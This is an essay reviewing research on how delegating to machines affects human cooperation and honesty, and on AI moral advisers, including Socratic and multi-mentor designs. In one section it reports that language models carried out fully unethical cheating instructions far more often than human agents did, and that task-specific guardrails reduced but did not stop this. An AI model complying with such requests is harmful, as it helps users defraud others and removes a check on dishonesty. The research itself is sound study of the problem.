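The number of groups is small, and a 90% risk makes it prudent as well as generous to pay. Members of a group that pays exactly 120 units keep an average of 20 each, while members of a group that pays nothing can expect to keep 4. A 2025 study by Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, removed that incentive. Its 460 participants played in groups of four with a target of 80 units and a 50% risk, so they could expect an average of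 20 units each whether their group paid 80 or nothing.

People who delegated still contributed more when the options in each round were 0, 2 and 4. When they could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, there was no significant difference in contributions, but groups that delegated reached the target significantly less often than groups that played for themselves, 91% of which succeeded. Some delegating groups narrowly missed the target because their agents were slightly miscalibrated and nobody could correct them during the game.

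Commitment is unlikely to be the only reason people cooperate more when they program a machine. In the 2019 car experiments, people who could change their programs at any time still cooperated more than people who were driving.

### Training an AI by example

People can also instruct a machine without writing rules, by letting it learn from what they do. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which participants decided whether to accept splits proposed by other people or by an AI. The researchers told only some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals.

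In the studies described in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, participants who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their choices no longer served as training data. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6.

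This persistence is the best sign in these experiments that specifying a machine's behaviour might change how a person acts afterwards. Kool, one of the researchers, relates it to habit formation. But the participants were still playing the same game, and rejecting $1 out of $10 is very different from being a fairer landlord. Their motive is also uncertain, because the researchers did not ask about it. Kool told WashU that people may not have felt much obligation to make AI more ethical, and that the set-up may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

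### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people tasks in which they could gain by lying, which nobody could do in the games above. In one task, participants saw the result of a die roll and could make more money by reporting a higher number. Some people reported for themselves, and others had a machine do it.

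The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), people in one condition gave the machine biased or unbiased training data, and in another they gave it a general goal that put profit or honesty first. Requests for cheating increased with both methods, and people could make the machine dishonest without telling it what to do. Köbis and colleagues found this increase both when people chose to delegate and when they had no choice, so it cannot be explained only by dishonest people choosing to delegate.

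The team also had people write instructions in ordinary language to both large language models and human agents. One participant told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". In this part of the research, people did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the machines were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions.

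### What the person has to spell out

The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that some studies required people to be more explicit than others. In the bargaining games, participants who wanted their agent to make a stingy offer had to enter that offer. In the die-roll task, participants who set a goal of profit never had to write "when I roll a two, report a six", so they could get the money and still believe they hadn't lied. People may also feel less responsible for what a machine does on their behalf.

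People can still give a machine specific instructions when they train it. In the phone negotiation, participants taught their agent with examples, and in Treiman and colleagues' studies the AI was supposed to learn from each decision. In both, people had to make every choice themselves. Köbis and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could use training data to influence the machine without deciding what it should report for each roll.

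Research on human representatives is consistent with these findings. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose an agent to divide money for them. They tended to choose the agents who would give away the least, and donations fell. De Melo and colleagues' participants, by contrast, became more insistent on fairness when they told a human representative how to answer each offer.

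*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023) reports an experiment in which 300 people, in pairs, drove small robotic cars by remote control. Automatic braking made drivers more willing to give way to each other, but norms of taking turns could collapse when drivers were able to leave the coordination to the machine. The experiment is only loosely comparable to programming a machine, because the drivers were not giving instructions for later.

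Researchers have tested parts of this explanation. Köbis and colleagues changed the method of instruction within the same kind of task and found that vaguer methods led to more requests for cheating. De Melo and colleagues showed that deciding case by case in advance has the same effect with or without an agent. Neither result shows that explicitness accounts for the difference between the two sets of studies, which also differ in other ways. For example, an ungenerous offer takes tickets from another player, whereas an inflated die roll may seem to harm only the researchers. A better test would keep the ultimatum game but replace the list of offers with a single setting that runs from "earn more" to "be fair". If people were then less fair than they are in person, that would strongly support the explanation.

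### The part played by ethical reasoning

Most of the machines in these experiments did not reason about ethics. The bargaining agents looked up the answer their owner had entered, and the agents in the shared-target games compared contributions with a threshold and paid accordingly. Participants in Treiman and colleagues' work were affected by their beliefs about the AI they thought they were training. The main exception is the language models in Köbis and colleagues' work, which can count as explicit ethical machines. Machines also carried out the most blatant requests to cheat in that work.

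The favourable results therefore support asking people to decide in advance and case by case, not the claim that machines able to reason about ethics improve people. A simpler tool, such as a form, could ask for these decisions. A landlord who had to write down how he would treat each kind of late payment before he knew which tenant was late might be fairer than one who decided on the day, even if a clerk rather than a machine carried out his instructions.

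Ethical reasoning in machines could even make people's behaviour worse. An owner who must give a simple machine exact instructions has to acknowledge what she is asking for, but she can merely hint to a machine that can work out what a situation requires. The participant who would "not be too sad" about a bit more money could not have given that instruction to a program that needed a number for each roll.

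The same ability could be useful if the machine responded to a hint with a question. It could tell the participant that the die shows a two and that he will earn more only if it reports a higher number, then ask whether he wants it to do that. He would have to say yes or no to a lie. If having to be explicit keeps people honest, this should reduce cheating. The benefit would depend on the machine recognising a moral problem in a vague request.

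### When the machine refuses

A machine can also reduce wrongdoing by declining to take part, as human agents sometimes do. An accountant may refuse to enter an invented expense, and a client who expects a refusal may never ask. Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that replacing the accountant with a language model weakens this check, even if clients are no more dishonest than before. The practical risk is considerable because AI can already fill out people's tax forms, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (2025).

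Köbis and colleagues tried to stop models from complying with dishonest requests by adding guardrails, which are instructions that tell the model what it must not do. Prohibitions that referred to the specific task reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

A machine can follow a rule against one known kind of cheating without reasoning about ethics. The designers of a die-reporting program, for example, can have it report the number shown. But people use language models for thousands of tasks, and nobody can write a specific prohibition for each. "Maximise my profit" is an innocent instruction to a program that compares savings accounts, but in the die-roll task it amounts to a request to lie. A general-purpose machine has to recognise the difference while remaining useful for legitimate purposes. If it refused to help with every false statement, it could not advise a poker player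 on when to bluff.

A machine that refuses to help someone cheat improves the outcome, but it may not improve the person. A taxpayer whose software rejects an invented deduction may still think the deduction is fine and intend to claim it next year. She may also find other software or fill in the form by hand. Refusal can still help if she fills it in by hand, because she would have to write the false figure herself. If people cheat more when they can avoid spelling out the lie, some of those who would have hinted at it to a machine will not write it down.

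## Advisers that correct bias and inconsistency in a person's judgement

A moral adviser would help someone while she is still working out what is right, whereas a machine that refuses to help her cheat acts only after she has decided to try. In the simplest proposals, the adviser takes her values as given and applies them more carefully than she could. It doesn't tire, it can find facts that she has no time to look up, and it has nothing to gain from the answer. If people often go wrong by their own standards, such a machine could improve their judgement without telling them what to value.

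### Applying the user's own values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software of this kind. In one of its examples, a person wants to recycle an empty cup but often chooses wrongly because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin will end up. People also fail by their own standards when prejudice distorts their judgement, even if they sincerely believe in equality. Sometimes they judge correctly but act otherwise because their will is weak or their blood sugar is low.

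The user first gives the adviser her values, either by entering them as principles or by answering questions about particular situations, from which the software works out rules. If she knows which tradition she wants to follow but not what it requires, she could choose a ready-made version, such as one that a Catholic expert has programmed. The software then gathers the facts relevant to her values. If she wants to eat out, for example, it would check how restaurants source their meat if she cares about animals, or what they pay their staff if she cares about social justice. It ranks the options by how well they fit her values and leaves the decision to her.

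Giubilini and Savulescu point to an existing phone app that finds restaurants serving vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food. The app is useful, but the ethical problem it solves is trivial because the user supplies the rule. The problem is harder when the restaurant whose meat comes from the best-treated animals pays its staff the least. The adviser then needs a measure of how much the user cares about animal welfare and about staff pay, which the user may not know herself.

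Software could try to infer this from her behaviour. But Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues warn in *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) that algorithms which learn preferences from behaviour get them wrong when psychological biases affect people's decisions. If the diner who cares about the climate keeps ordering steak, the software may infer that she cares very little about it. It would then recommend steakhouses and reinforce the failing she wanted it to correct.

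### What remains of the ideal observer

Giubilini and Savulescu model their adviser on the ideal observer described by the philosopher Roderick Firth, who in 1952 analysed moral statements in terms of how such an observer would react to them. The adviser has only some of this observer's traits.

| Firth's ideal observer | The adviser |
|---|---|
| Knows every non-ethical fact | Dropped: it looks only for facts that the user's values make relevant |
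| Can imagine and use all those facts at once | Kept in part: it handles more information than a person can |
| Disinterested | Kept, unless the user tells it to favour someone |
| Dispassionate | Kept, though it may advise the user on which emotions are fitting |
| Consistent | Kept: the same values, facts and request produce the same advice |
| Otherwise a normal person | Dropped: the user supplies the ordinary human qualities |
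| Absolutist: its judgements don't depend on anyone's point of view | Dropped: its advice depends on the user's principles |

The last change matters most. An absolutist observer could conclude that it is wrong to eat at a certain restaurant, while the adviser concludes only that someone with the user's principles ought to eat elsewhere. Giubilini and Savulescu want this limit because it respects the user's autonomy, but it weakens the promise to remove self-interest. Although the machine has no interests of its own, a user who ranks her career above her colleagues will get advice that serves her career.

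Some of the advice will surprise the user, and Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a strength. A utilitarian might learn that her principles require her to give half her income to charity. She could accept that duty, settle on giving a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian after all. By adjusting her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together, she would move towards what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. But the last two responses also save her money, and nothing in the procedure shows whether she chose one because she had found a flaw in utilitarianism or because she wanted to keep the money.

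### Who gets the kidney

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, apply the ideal-observer idea to decisions in which a mistake can be fatal. A transplant surgeon told them about being called at 3 a.m. after a kidney donor had died in a car crash. The surgeon had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to review their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a machine that predicts what such a surgeon would decide if he were informed, rational and impartial.

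The researchers first survey people about which features of patients should affect who gets a kidney and which should not. They plan to include doctors and hospital administrators as well as the public. They edit the answers to remove vagueness and repetition, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the revised list with new participants. In the team's preliminary surveys, almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success should count. The vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not. People disagreed about criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants.

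People seem better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much each should weigh, so the researchers infer the weights from choices. Participants see pairs of patients whose features conflict, and either give the kidney to one or flip a coin. The researchers then use machine learning to model each participant's judgements, and test the model on new cases. Because the model uses features that people themselves named, it can show why someone favoured one patient over another.

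The next step is to correct the model. Researchers can find out how much ignorance affects people's choices by giving participants different amounts of information and comparing what they choose. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take this idea from Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers can detect confusion by varying how much participants have to consider. Someone who gives great weight to a patient's drinking when she sees nine features, but not when she sees three, may be confused by the longer list. Researchers reduce bias by leaving out the features that people agree should not count.

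### A small allocation with invented weights

Suppose a surgeon has judged several hundred pairs of patients who need a kidney (the numbers here are invented). She has no preference between a patient who would gain two more years of life from the kidney and one who has waited a year longer, so she values a year of waiting as much as two years of life. She also has no preference between a patient from a wealthy district and an otherwise identical patient from elsewhere who has waited two years longer, so she values living in the wealthy district as much as two years of waiting.

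If each year of life scores 1 point, a year of waiting scores 2 and the address scores 4. The model can use these scores to predict her choice between two new patients.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life the kidney should add | 12 years: 12 points | 10 years: 10 points |
| Years on the waiting list | 4 years: 8 points | 6 years: 12 points |
| Lives in the wealthy district | Yes: 4 points | No: 0 points |
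| Total | 24 | 22 |
| Total without the address | 20 | 22 |

The model predicts that she will choose A. But she said in the survey that wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, and without the address she would choose B. Her choices conflict with a standard she accepts. She could hardly have discovered this from any single decision, because in each one she could point to some other difference between the patients.

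The surgeon might agree that she has been unfair, or she might reply that patients from that district live close to the hospital and rarely miss a check-up, which makes a transplant more likely to succeed. Almost everyone accepts the likelihood of success as a reason for choosing a patient, so what looked like a bias towards the rich may be a crude way of applying a principle she holds on reflection. The model cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict the same choices. The sensible response is to record each patient's attendance directly. If B has never missed a check-up, the surgeon's explanation gives her no reason to prefer A.

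Deleting the address may also leave some bias behind. Richer people tend to live longer, so wealth may account for some of A's 12 years. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect such indirect bias and suggest checking for it by comparing, for example, how often black and white patients receive a kidney when their other features are equal. But this check will miss any bias that works through a feature the researchers hold equal, such as life expectancy. Whether to hold life expectancy equal is partly a moral question.

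Real judgements are also more complicated than this table. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt that each consideration has a fixed weight, since having five children may count in a patient's favour unless he has been convicted of child abuse. They hope machine learning can capture more of these interactions than people can, but do not expect perfection. They had not tested all the proposed corrections when they published the method.

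Another difficulty in correcting for ignorance is that an experiment may show that 30% of participants change their minds when they learn more about dialysis, but not whether this surgeon would. Unless she has taken part in such experiments, the machine has to estimate her response from the responses of people like her.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would leave the decision with the surgeon. If the machine's judgement matches hers at 3 a.m., she can be more confident, and if it differs, she has reason to stop and think or to consult others. A match should reassure her less than agreement from a colleague who reached the same view independently, because the machine learned from her own judgements. It can help her avoid errors caused by tiredness, but it will repeat any error that she makes when rested and that the corrections miss.

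### Seeing one's own bias in a machine

The model could also show the surgeon a pattern that she would not otherwise notice. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, studied whether people recognise their biases more easily when the decisions seem to come from a machine. They ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, according to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*. Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* explains that some tasks used Airbnb and Lyft ratings, and that the researchers varied names and pictures that should have made no difference.

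Participants judged how much bias had affected a set of decisions. Some decisions came from a real algorithm, and others were the participants' own ratings, which the researchers said an algorithm had made. In both cases, participants saw more bias in the decisions attributed to an algorithm than in those presented as their own.

The experiments with disguised ratings are the most informative, because only the supposed source of the ratings differed. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* reports that the result also held when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching the bias judgements of someone else who had seen the same decisions. General suspicion of algorithms is an unlikely explanation, because participants were more likely to see the influence of racial bias in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, but equally likely to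 see the influence of defensible considerations in both. They were also as good at detecting bias in algorithms trained on their own decisions as in other people's decisions, which suggests they were lenient with themselves.

Participants were also more likely to correct biased decisions they attributed to an algorithm than those they attributed to themselves. By the standards discussed earlier, this is good evidence of an improvement in judgement. Hardly anyone defends giving a driver a lower rating because of race, and people who correct this bias seem to be applying a norm they accept. The transplant surgeon might likewise find it easier to admit that a model favours the wealthy district than to admit that she does.

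But correcting a rating that people believe a machine made is different from rating the next driver fairly. Morewedge told Advanced Science News that the work was at an early stage, and he described recognising a bias as the first step in removing it. The experiments also don't support the idea that a machine must reason about ethics to help, because the algorithms only displayed a pattern and the participants made the moral judgements.

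Machines can also make people more biased. In experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a biased algorithm increased participants' bias by as much as an accurate one increased their accuracy. Yet participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. If the surgeon's adviser has learned her preference for the wealthy district and nobody has corrected it, its advice could strengthen her preference without her noticing.

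### When the user's values are the problem

An adviser can help a person act on bad values, as the example of the indifferent landlord showed. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, distinguish between aligning a person's decisions with her core values and improving her morally. Morally improving someone whose values are badly wrong would require changing those values.

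Giubilini and Savulescu respond that a panel of moral experts could build in "moral filters" so that the adviser would never recommend killing or stealing, for example. They accept that either may sometimes be justified, but think such cases are rare enough for the adviser to remain useful. The filters would still let through a good deal of ordinary unkindness, because much of it is legal. A landlord could still ask how much he can raise an elderly tenant's rent before she moves out.

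Stricter filters create other problems. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a filter against racial discrimination whose user wants to give preference to minority-owned businesses. The designers would have to decide whether her wish counts as discrimination, which would mean taking a side in a moral dispute.

Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the adviser would broaden people's values over time by showing them the full consequences of their actions and suggesting what admired moral leaders had chosen. They write that it might even become a "persuader". That would help with the landlord, but much of the proposal's appeal was that an adviser applying only the user's own values could claim to respect her autonomy. If it tries to change those values, it needs a defence of the ones it promotes.

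Even an adviser that does not change the surgeon's values will contain other people's. O'Neill and colleagues point out that designers must choose, for instance, how to present the options, and that their order can affect how people reason. They doubt that a user could ever confirm that the system was serving her own values rather than someone else's. The surgeon can check her adviser to some extent because its model uses features she recognises, but a user who sees only the final recommendation has much less information to check it with.

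The adviser would also hold an unusually revealing record of the user's values. O'Neill and colleagues expect that employers, spouses, landlords and governments would want to see it. A patient whom the surgeon had passed over would want to know about the 4 points for living in the wealthy district. The surgeon might reasonably refuse to train a model that could be used as evidence against her, even though it could also make her fairer.

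### Values that conflict and change

Liu and colleagues make a more basic objection. Giubilini and Savulescu's design for an adviser seems to depend on people having fairly stable values that bias and tiredness prevent them from applying. Psychological research suggests instead that people partly construct their values in response to the situation and their options. There may never be a time when someone is free of bias and can enter her true values into the adviser. A shocking event, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, can also change a person's values quickly.

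Some apparent inconsistencies may be useful. When people blame someone, they consider whether he caused the harm, whether he meant to and how bad it was. When they praise someone, they care less about cause, intention and outcome and more about his motive. Liu and colleagues argue that blame mainly serves retribution, while praise helps to build relationships. An adviser that made people treat the two alike would remove a difference that serves a purpose.

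This is a serious objection to any adviser that treats every inconsistency as a fault, but some inconsistencies may still be faults. The surgeon's preference for the wealthy district might also have arisen from the way her mind responds to situations, and she would still have reason to drop it if she could not justify it. An adviser can point out an inconsistency and let her decide whether it serves a purpose. Advisers designed to ask people questions instead of giving them answers take this idea further.

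Part of the objection has also weakened since 2022. Liu and colleagues thought that an adviser that could follow each person's changing priorities would have to be something like a general artificial intelligence, which they did not consider. A language model doesn't need a fixed list of values, because the user can explain in her own words what matters to her today. However, if she puts loyalty first one day and honesty the next, the model has no obvious way to tell which choice she would regret.

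People may also reject advice that they dislike. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people's willingness to act on an AI's judgements depended on whether those judgements matched their existing moral and political views. They infer that people would accept advice they agree with and dismiss the rest. The adviser would then fail where people most need it, because someone who is biased will judge the advice with the same bias. An adviser that learned from which recommendations users accepted could also gradually stop making unwelcome ones, which Liu and colleagues call "self-reinforcing cheerleading".

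They present this as a prediction, and later experiments have measured more directly how people respond to a machine's moral advice. Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal depends on users being willing to hear that they are wrong. A person who installs an adviser because she wants to treat animals better has already shown some of that willingness, at least about animals.

Liu and colleagues think a narrower adviser for doctors might be feasible. Medicine has trained clinical ethicists and plenty of records, as well as the agreement among ethicists that drew the Andersons to the field. Such a system could also learn from past decisions, but only if they were good ones. Liu and colleagues doubt that a police adviser would give ethical recommendations about black citizens if it had learned from past policing. They also report that IBM Watson, which Giubilini and Savulescu used to illustrate how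 an adviser might work, gave unsafe cancer recommendations. They add that its single aim of maximising disease-free survival did not account for what individual patients valued.

### Whether a machine would reason better than a person

Some writers make a bolder claim than Giubilini and Savulescu do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who imagined leaving the planet to machines that would be "a vast improvement over us". They also discuss the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that ethical military robots would not rape or pillage as human soldiers sometimes do. Arkin's point concerns conduct more than reasoning, since a robot may not pillage because it has no wish to, without reasoning about ethics at all.

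Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that a machine can be a better moral reasoner only if there is a standard of moral truth to judge it by. Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist and whether anyone could know them. If a machine presented people with a moral truth that nobody had suspected, they would have to take it on faith.

Formosa and Ryan reply with the case of a car that must either hit a tree and kill its passenger or carry on and kill a child. A human driver would act on instinct, because there is no time to think. A computer might have time to weigh moral considerations, and they argue that it is better to do so before making a life-and-death decision. They say this requires no assumption about objective moral truth.

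The example shows that a machine can consider more in a second than a person can, but not that it would reach a better decision. A car that carefully applied a rule to protect whichever person had the higher income would do worse than a driver who swerved by instinct. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's approach offers a better reply. Most people agree that ignorance, confusion and favouritism make moral judgements worse, and they criticise one another on these grounds. A machine that makes fewer such errors is better in those respects, whatever the truth about morality. This supports using the machine to check for them, but gives no reason to trust it on whether autonomy matters more than welfare.

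Van Wynsberghe and Robbins' other objection is that a machine without emotions cannot judge well if, as some philosophers believe, emotion is a necessary part of moral judgement. Advocates of moral machines instead treat emotion as a source of error.

Giubilini and Savulescu reply that emotions serve two purposes, both imperfectly. They can stand in for calculations that people have no time to make, and they draw attention to features of a situation before anyone has thought about it. Disgust, for example, can alert people to antisocial behaviour, but it also leads some people to condemn homosexuality. A machine could do the calculation itself and point out the features that matter according to the user's values. Formosa and Ryan similarly suggest that emotions may be useful shortcuts for humans but not essential to every good decision-maker. They add that designers may be able to program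 something that works like guilt, although the machine would feel nothing.

The argument about calculation is convincing, but the one about attention depends on what the machine can detect. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation, but her husband answers every question for her. A nurse may feel uneasy before she can say why. If the adviser's only input is "patient consents", it can't detect the problem. A language model given a full description of the conversation might well pick out the husband's behaviour. It doesn't need to feel uneasy to give good advice, as long as it picks out such details reliably, which researchers can test. But someone has to include the husband in the description, and the nurse is more likely to do so if she felt uneasy herself.

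Giubilini and Savulescu concede that an adviser cannot take over some of what emotions do. On some views, a person has to feel approval to accept that an act is right. They also note that emotions connect judgement with action, citing patients with brain damage who know how they ought to behave but don't behave that way. As a partial remedy, Giubilini and Savulescu suggest sensors that would warn the user when her physical state might distort her decisions. Someone with low blood sugar could learn that she is likely to be aggressive and postpone a difficult conversation. The warning might prevent a quarrel without the machine having to reason about ethics.

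## Advisers that question people instead of answering them

A landlord who returns a deposit because an app told him to has done the right thing. But if he cannot say why it was right, he may be no better a person than before, and he will need the app again when the next tenant leaves. Philosophers use the term "deference" for adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, without grasping the reasons. Any advice that says what to do risks encouraging deference, so several philosophers have proposed advisers that ask questions instead.

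### What is wrong with taking a machine's word

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) illustrates the problem with a man and a woman deciding whether to go for a walk. He can tell her that it is raining, or he can point at the window so that she sees the rain herself. She learns the same fact either way, but her belief depends on his trustworthiness if he tells her.

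People learn most of their history and science on trust, and nobody criticises them for it. Landes and colleagues collect three arguments that moral beliefs should not be acquired in the same way. In one, the philosopher Alison Hills argues that people can gain knowledge on trust, but not understanding. A child can learn from a teacher that she must not steal from a friend. But unless she also understands why, she will not know whether she may give away a coat that the friend left at her house a year ago.

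Iskra Fileva argues that a community needs people who use their own moral judgement, because otherwise nobody would catch the moral mistakes that priests, parents and philosophers make. Someone who always defers is free-riding on those who don't, though she allows that deference is sometimes acceptable. Her argument seems stronger for machines than for priests, because millions of people may consult the same model and repeat the same mistake.

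Robert Howell and Roger Crisp base their arguments on virtue, which people develop through practice, the way they learn an instrument. If someone becomes a vegan only because a philosopher friend told her to, she acts like a person who cares about animals, but she has not come to see anything wrong with eating them.

However, if the landlord follows the advice, the tenant gets his deposit back whether or not the landlord understands the reasons. Landes and colleagues set this aside by defining moral enhancement as an improvement in a person's motives, and they concede that advice that gives verdicts could improve behaviour without improving motives. This is a large concession for anyone who mainly cares how people treat one another, since a tenant facing eviction would prefer a landlord who obeys a good app to one with growing moral insight.

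Hills's argument holds up better against this reply than the other two do, because understanding also affects outcomes. The app can help only when the landlord realises that he has a moral question and asks it. If he understood why tenants need security, he might notice that a plan to renovate in January would leave a family without heating. The argument from virtue is weaker when the mistakes he makes while practising harm other people. Deference looks reasonable when there is little time, the stakes for others are high and someone has good evidence that the adviser is reliable. Such evidence is hard to get for moral advice from machines.

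### How a Socratic assistant would work

In 2020 the ethicists Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant, a moral adviser that asks questions and tests the user's reasons instead of giving a verdict. They named it after Socrates, who questioned people's opinions to expose their weak points. As Landes and colleagues describe it, the assistant looks for faults in the user's reasoning rather than starting from a list of values, whether hers or an expert's, and leaves the decision to her. Lara developed the idea further in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), aiming to strengthen people's capacity to decide for themselves.

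The assistant would check several things. Applied to the woman whose dying father does not know about her brother's debts, they might produce questions like these:

| What the assistant checks | A question it might ask her |
|---|---|
| Facts | Do the debts affect anything your father still has to decide? |
| Clarity | What do you mean by "disloyal"? |
| Logic | You say people have a right to know about their own affairs. Why is your father an exception? |
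| Views in ethical debate | Some people think kindness can justify silence but not a lie. Do you agree? |
| Her own limitations | You have been at the hospital all night. Would you say the same after some sleep? |
| Carrying out the decision | Who should tell him, and when? |

Suppose she first says she won't tell her father, because the news would only hurt him and it would be disloyal to her brother. The assistant asks whether the debts affect anything her father still has to decide. She remembers that he has named her brother executor, which will put him in charge of the estate. The assistant asks what she means by "disloyal", and whether her brother told her in confidence. He didn't, and she found out from a letter. It asks whether she still thinks the news would only hurt her father. She doesn't, but she would rather not break it herself, so she decides to give her brother until Sunday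 to tell him.

A verdict adviser that saw only her first message might reply that she should tell her father gently, because his interest in settling his affairs outweighs her brother's embarrassment. This advice is sensible and takes ten seconds to read. But she could follow it without thinking about the executor, and the idea of letting her brother speak first would not have come up. If he later asked why she had told their father, she could give him only the machine's reason.

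The two kinds of adviser differ less in practice than this suggests. A good adviser that gives verdicts would ask for missing facts before answering, and the woman could argue with its answer. Answering questions also takes time and effort, which she may not have at her father's bedside.

### Prompting thought without giving orders

Landes and colleagues call advisers that people are expected to obey "authority machines" and those that help people make up their own minds "inspiration machines". Either kind can ask questions or make statements. If a machine asks a diner whether she is sure she wants the steak instead of the vegan pizza, the question works as a command. If a machine tells her that steak is the right choice because it will give her the most pleasure, she might realise, on seeing her usual reason stated so baldly, that she does not accept it.

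A machine can also inspire someone without being an expert. Landes and colleagues imagine a biologist whose coworker always jokes that she got the statistics wrong in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back, and she finds a real mistake that he knew nothing about. In the same way, a language model could ask the woman a useful question without having any reliable view about fathers and debts. This is probably the best argument for advisers that ask questions, because it doesn't require showing that a machine is right about ethics.

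The machine still needs some credibility. Landes and colleagues add that the biologist would normally laugh off the joke, but would check her work if a colleague trained in statistics asked the same question seriously. Users must therefore take the assistant seriously enough to think about its questions, but not so seriously that they treat every question as a hint about the right answer. This will be hard to achieve, especially since people usually want an assistant to save them effort.

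The assistant must also challenge its user, even if that annoys them. Richter (2026) argues in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that people need resistance to develop critical judgement, and that technology tends to remove this resistance. Good friends and teachers do not approve of every idea. If an assistant asked the woman how she felt and then praised her answer, its question would not test her judgement.

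### Several advisers who disagree

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, think the Socratic assistant is too bland. They write that Socrates had a point of view and was "not a neutral librarian". They doubt anyone can learn moral judgement from a machine that only checks facts and logic. Moral understanding has grown through arguments between people who held different views, so Volkman and Gabriels want machines that reproduce such arguments.

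Volkman and Gabriels' system would contain several AI "mentors", such as a virtual Socrates, a virtual Epictetus, a virtual Confucius and more modern thinkers. Each would argue with the user, and possibly with the other mentors, from its own position. The user would stay in charge, like the editor of a book that keeps growing. Developers could add one mentor at a time. Volkman and Gabriels thought this feasible even with GPT-3, an early language model, because a version trained on the works of Daniel Dennett had produced text that Dennett experts often mistook for his own.

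For the woman with the dying father, Epictetus might ask which parts of the situation she can control, and Confucius might ask what she owes as a daughter and a sister. If they disagreed, she would find it harder to defer to them, since she could not obey both. But she could choose to listen only to the one who agreed with her. The voices may also differ less than they seem to if one model produces them all, because its leanings could affect what it presents as important to each thinker.

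Volkman and Gabriels accept that a "bewildering array" of perspectives could make moral improvement harder and might leave the user with no answer, but they regard this as the proper effect of philosophy. This approach suits a student who has a term to spend on the question better than someone who has to decide within days. They also propose to measure success as a philosophy teacher would, by the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity of what the user contributes to the conversation, but a person could do well on all four without treating other people any better.

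### Values that change over a life

An adviser may also need to know how its user has changed. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggest that a person's values are fairly stable in the short term but that her choices and experiences change them over the years. They draw on Liu and colleagues' objection to the adviser that two of them, Giubilini and Savulescu, had proposed earlier.

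They give the example of an environmentalist whose family lives far away. She can afford to fly there, but the trip would greatly increase her carbon footprint. She has to weigh the climate against her family and also decide which commitment matters more to the person she is or wants to be. Introspection may not tell her which one does. On one philosophical account, people learn their own values partly the way they learn other people's, by inferring them from past actions and feelings.

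The proposed adviser, iSAGE, would help with that inference. It would be a language model further trained on material the user selects, such as her reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires and conversations about dilemmas. It might also use records of her behaviour. It could run on her device to protect her privacy. It might show the environmentalist that she has flown home every winter for six years and written each spring that she regretted it, or that she stopped regretting it after her niece was born.

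This could help someone see a pattern that her friends have already noticed. The flights alone, like the diner's steak orders, would not show whether she was following her values, but her diary might. A "digital ethical twin", as Giubilini and colleagues call it, could also be hard to contradict, since it would quote her own words. She might then feel bound by the person she was at 25, which is the opposite of what its designers want. They present iSAGE as hypothetical and say its feasibility is uncertain.

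### What trials have measured

Researchers have begun to test chatbots that question people or teach them about ethics. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports the largest tests, two preregistered experiments on contentious American policy issues with 5,000 participants. In one, an AI prompted people to set out the arguments for their position on gun regulation based on mental health. Other participants wrote reflections, or used an AI that either helped them regulate their emotions or corrected their grammar. The Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than these alternatives did.

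The comparison with reflective writing is valuable because it suggests that the dialogue added something to what people could do by writing on their own. The outcome is harder to interpret, because it is a change in judgement and a moderate position is not always better than an extreme one. In the United States of 1850, for example, wanting to abolish slavery at once was an extreme view.

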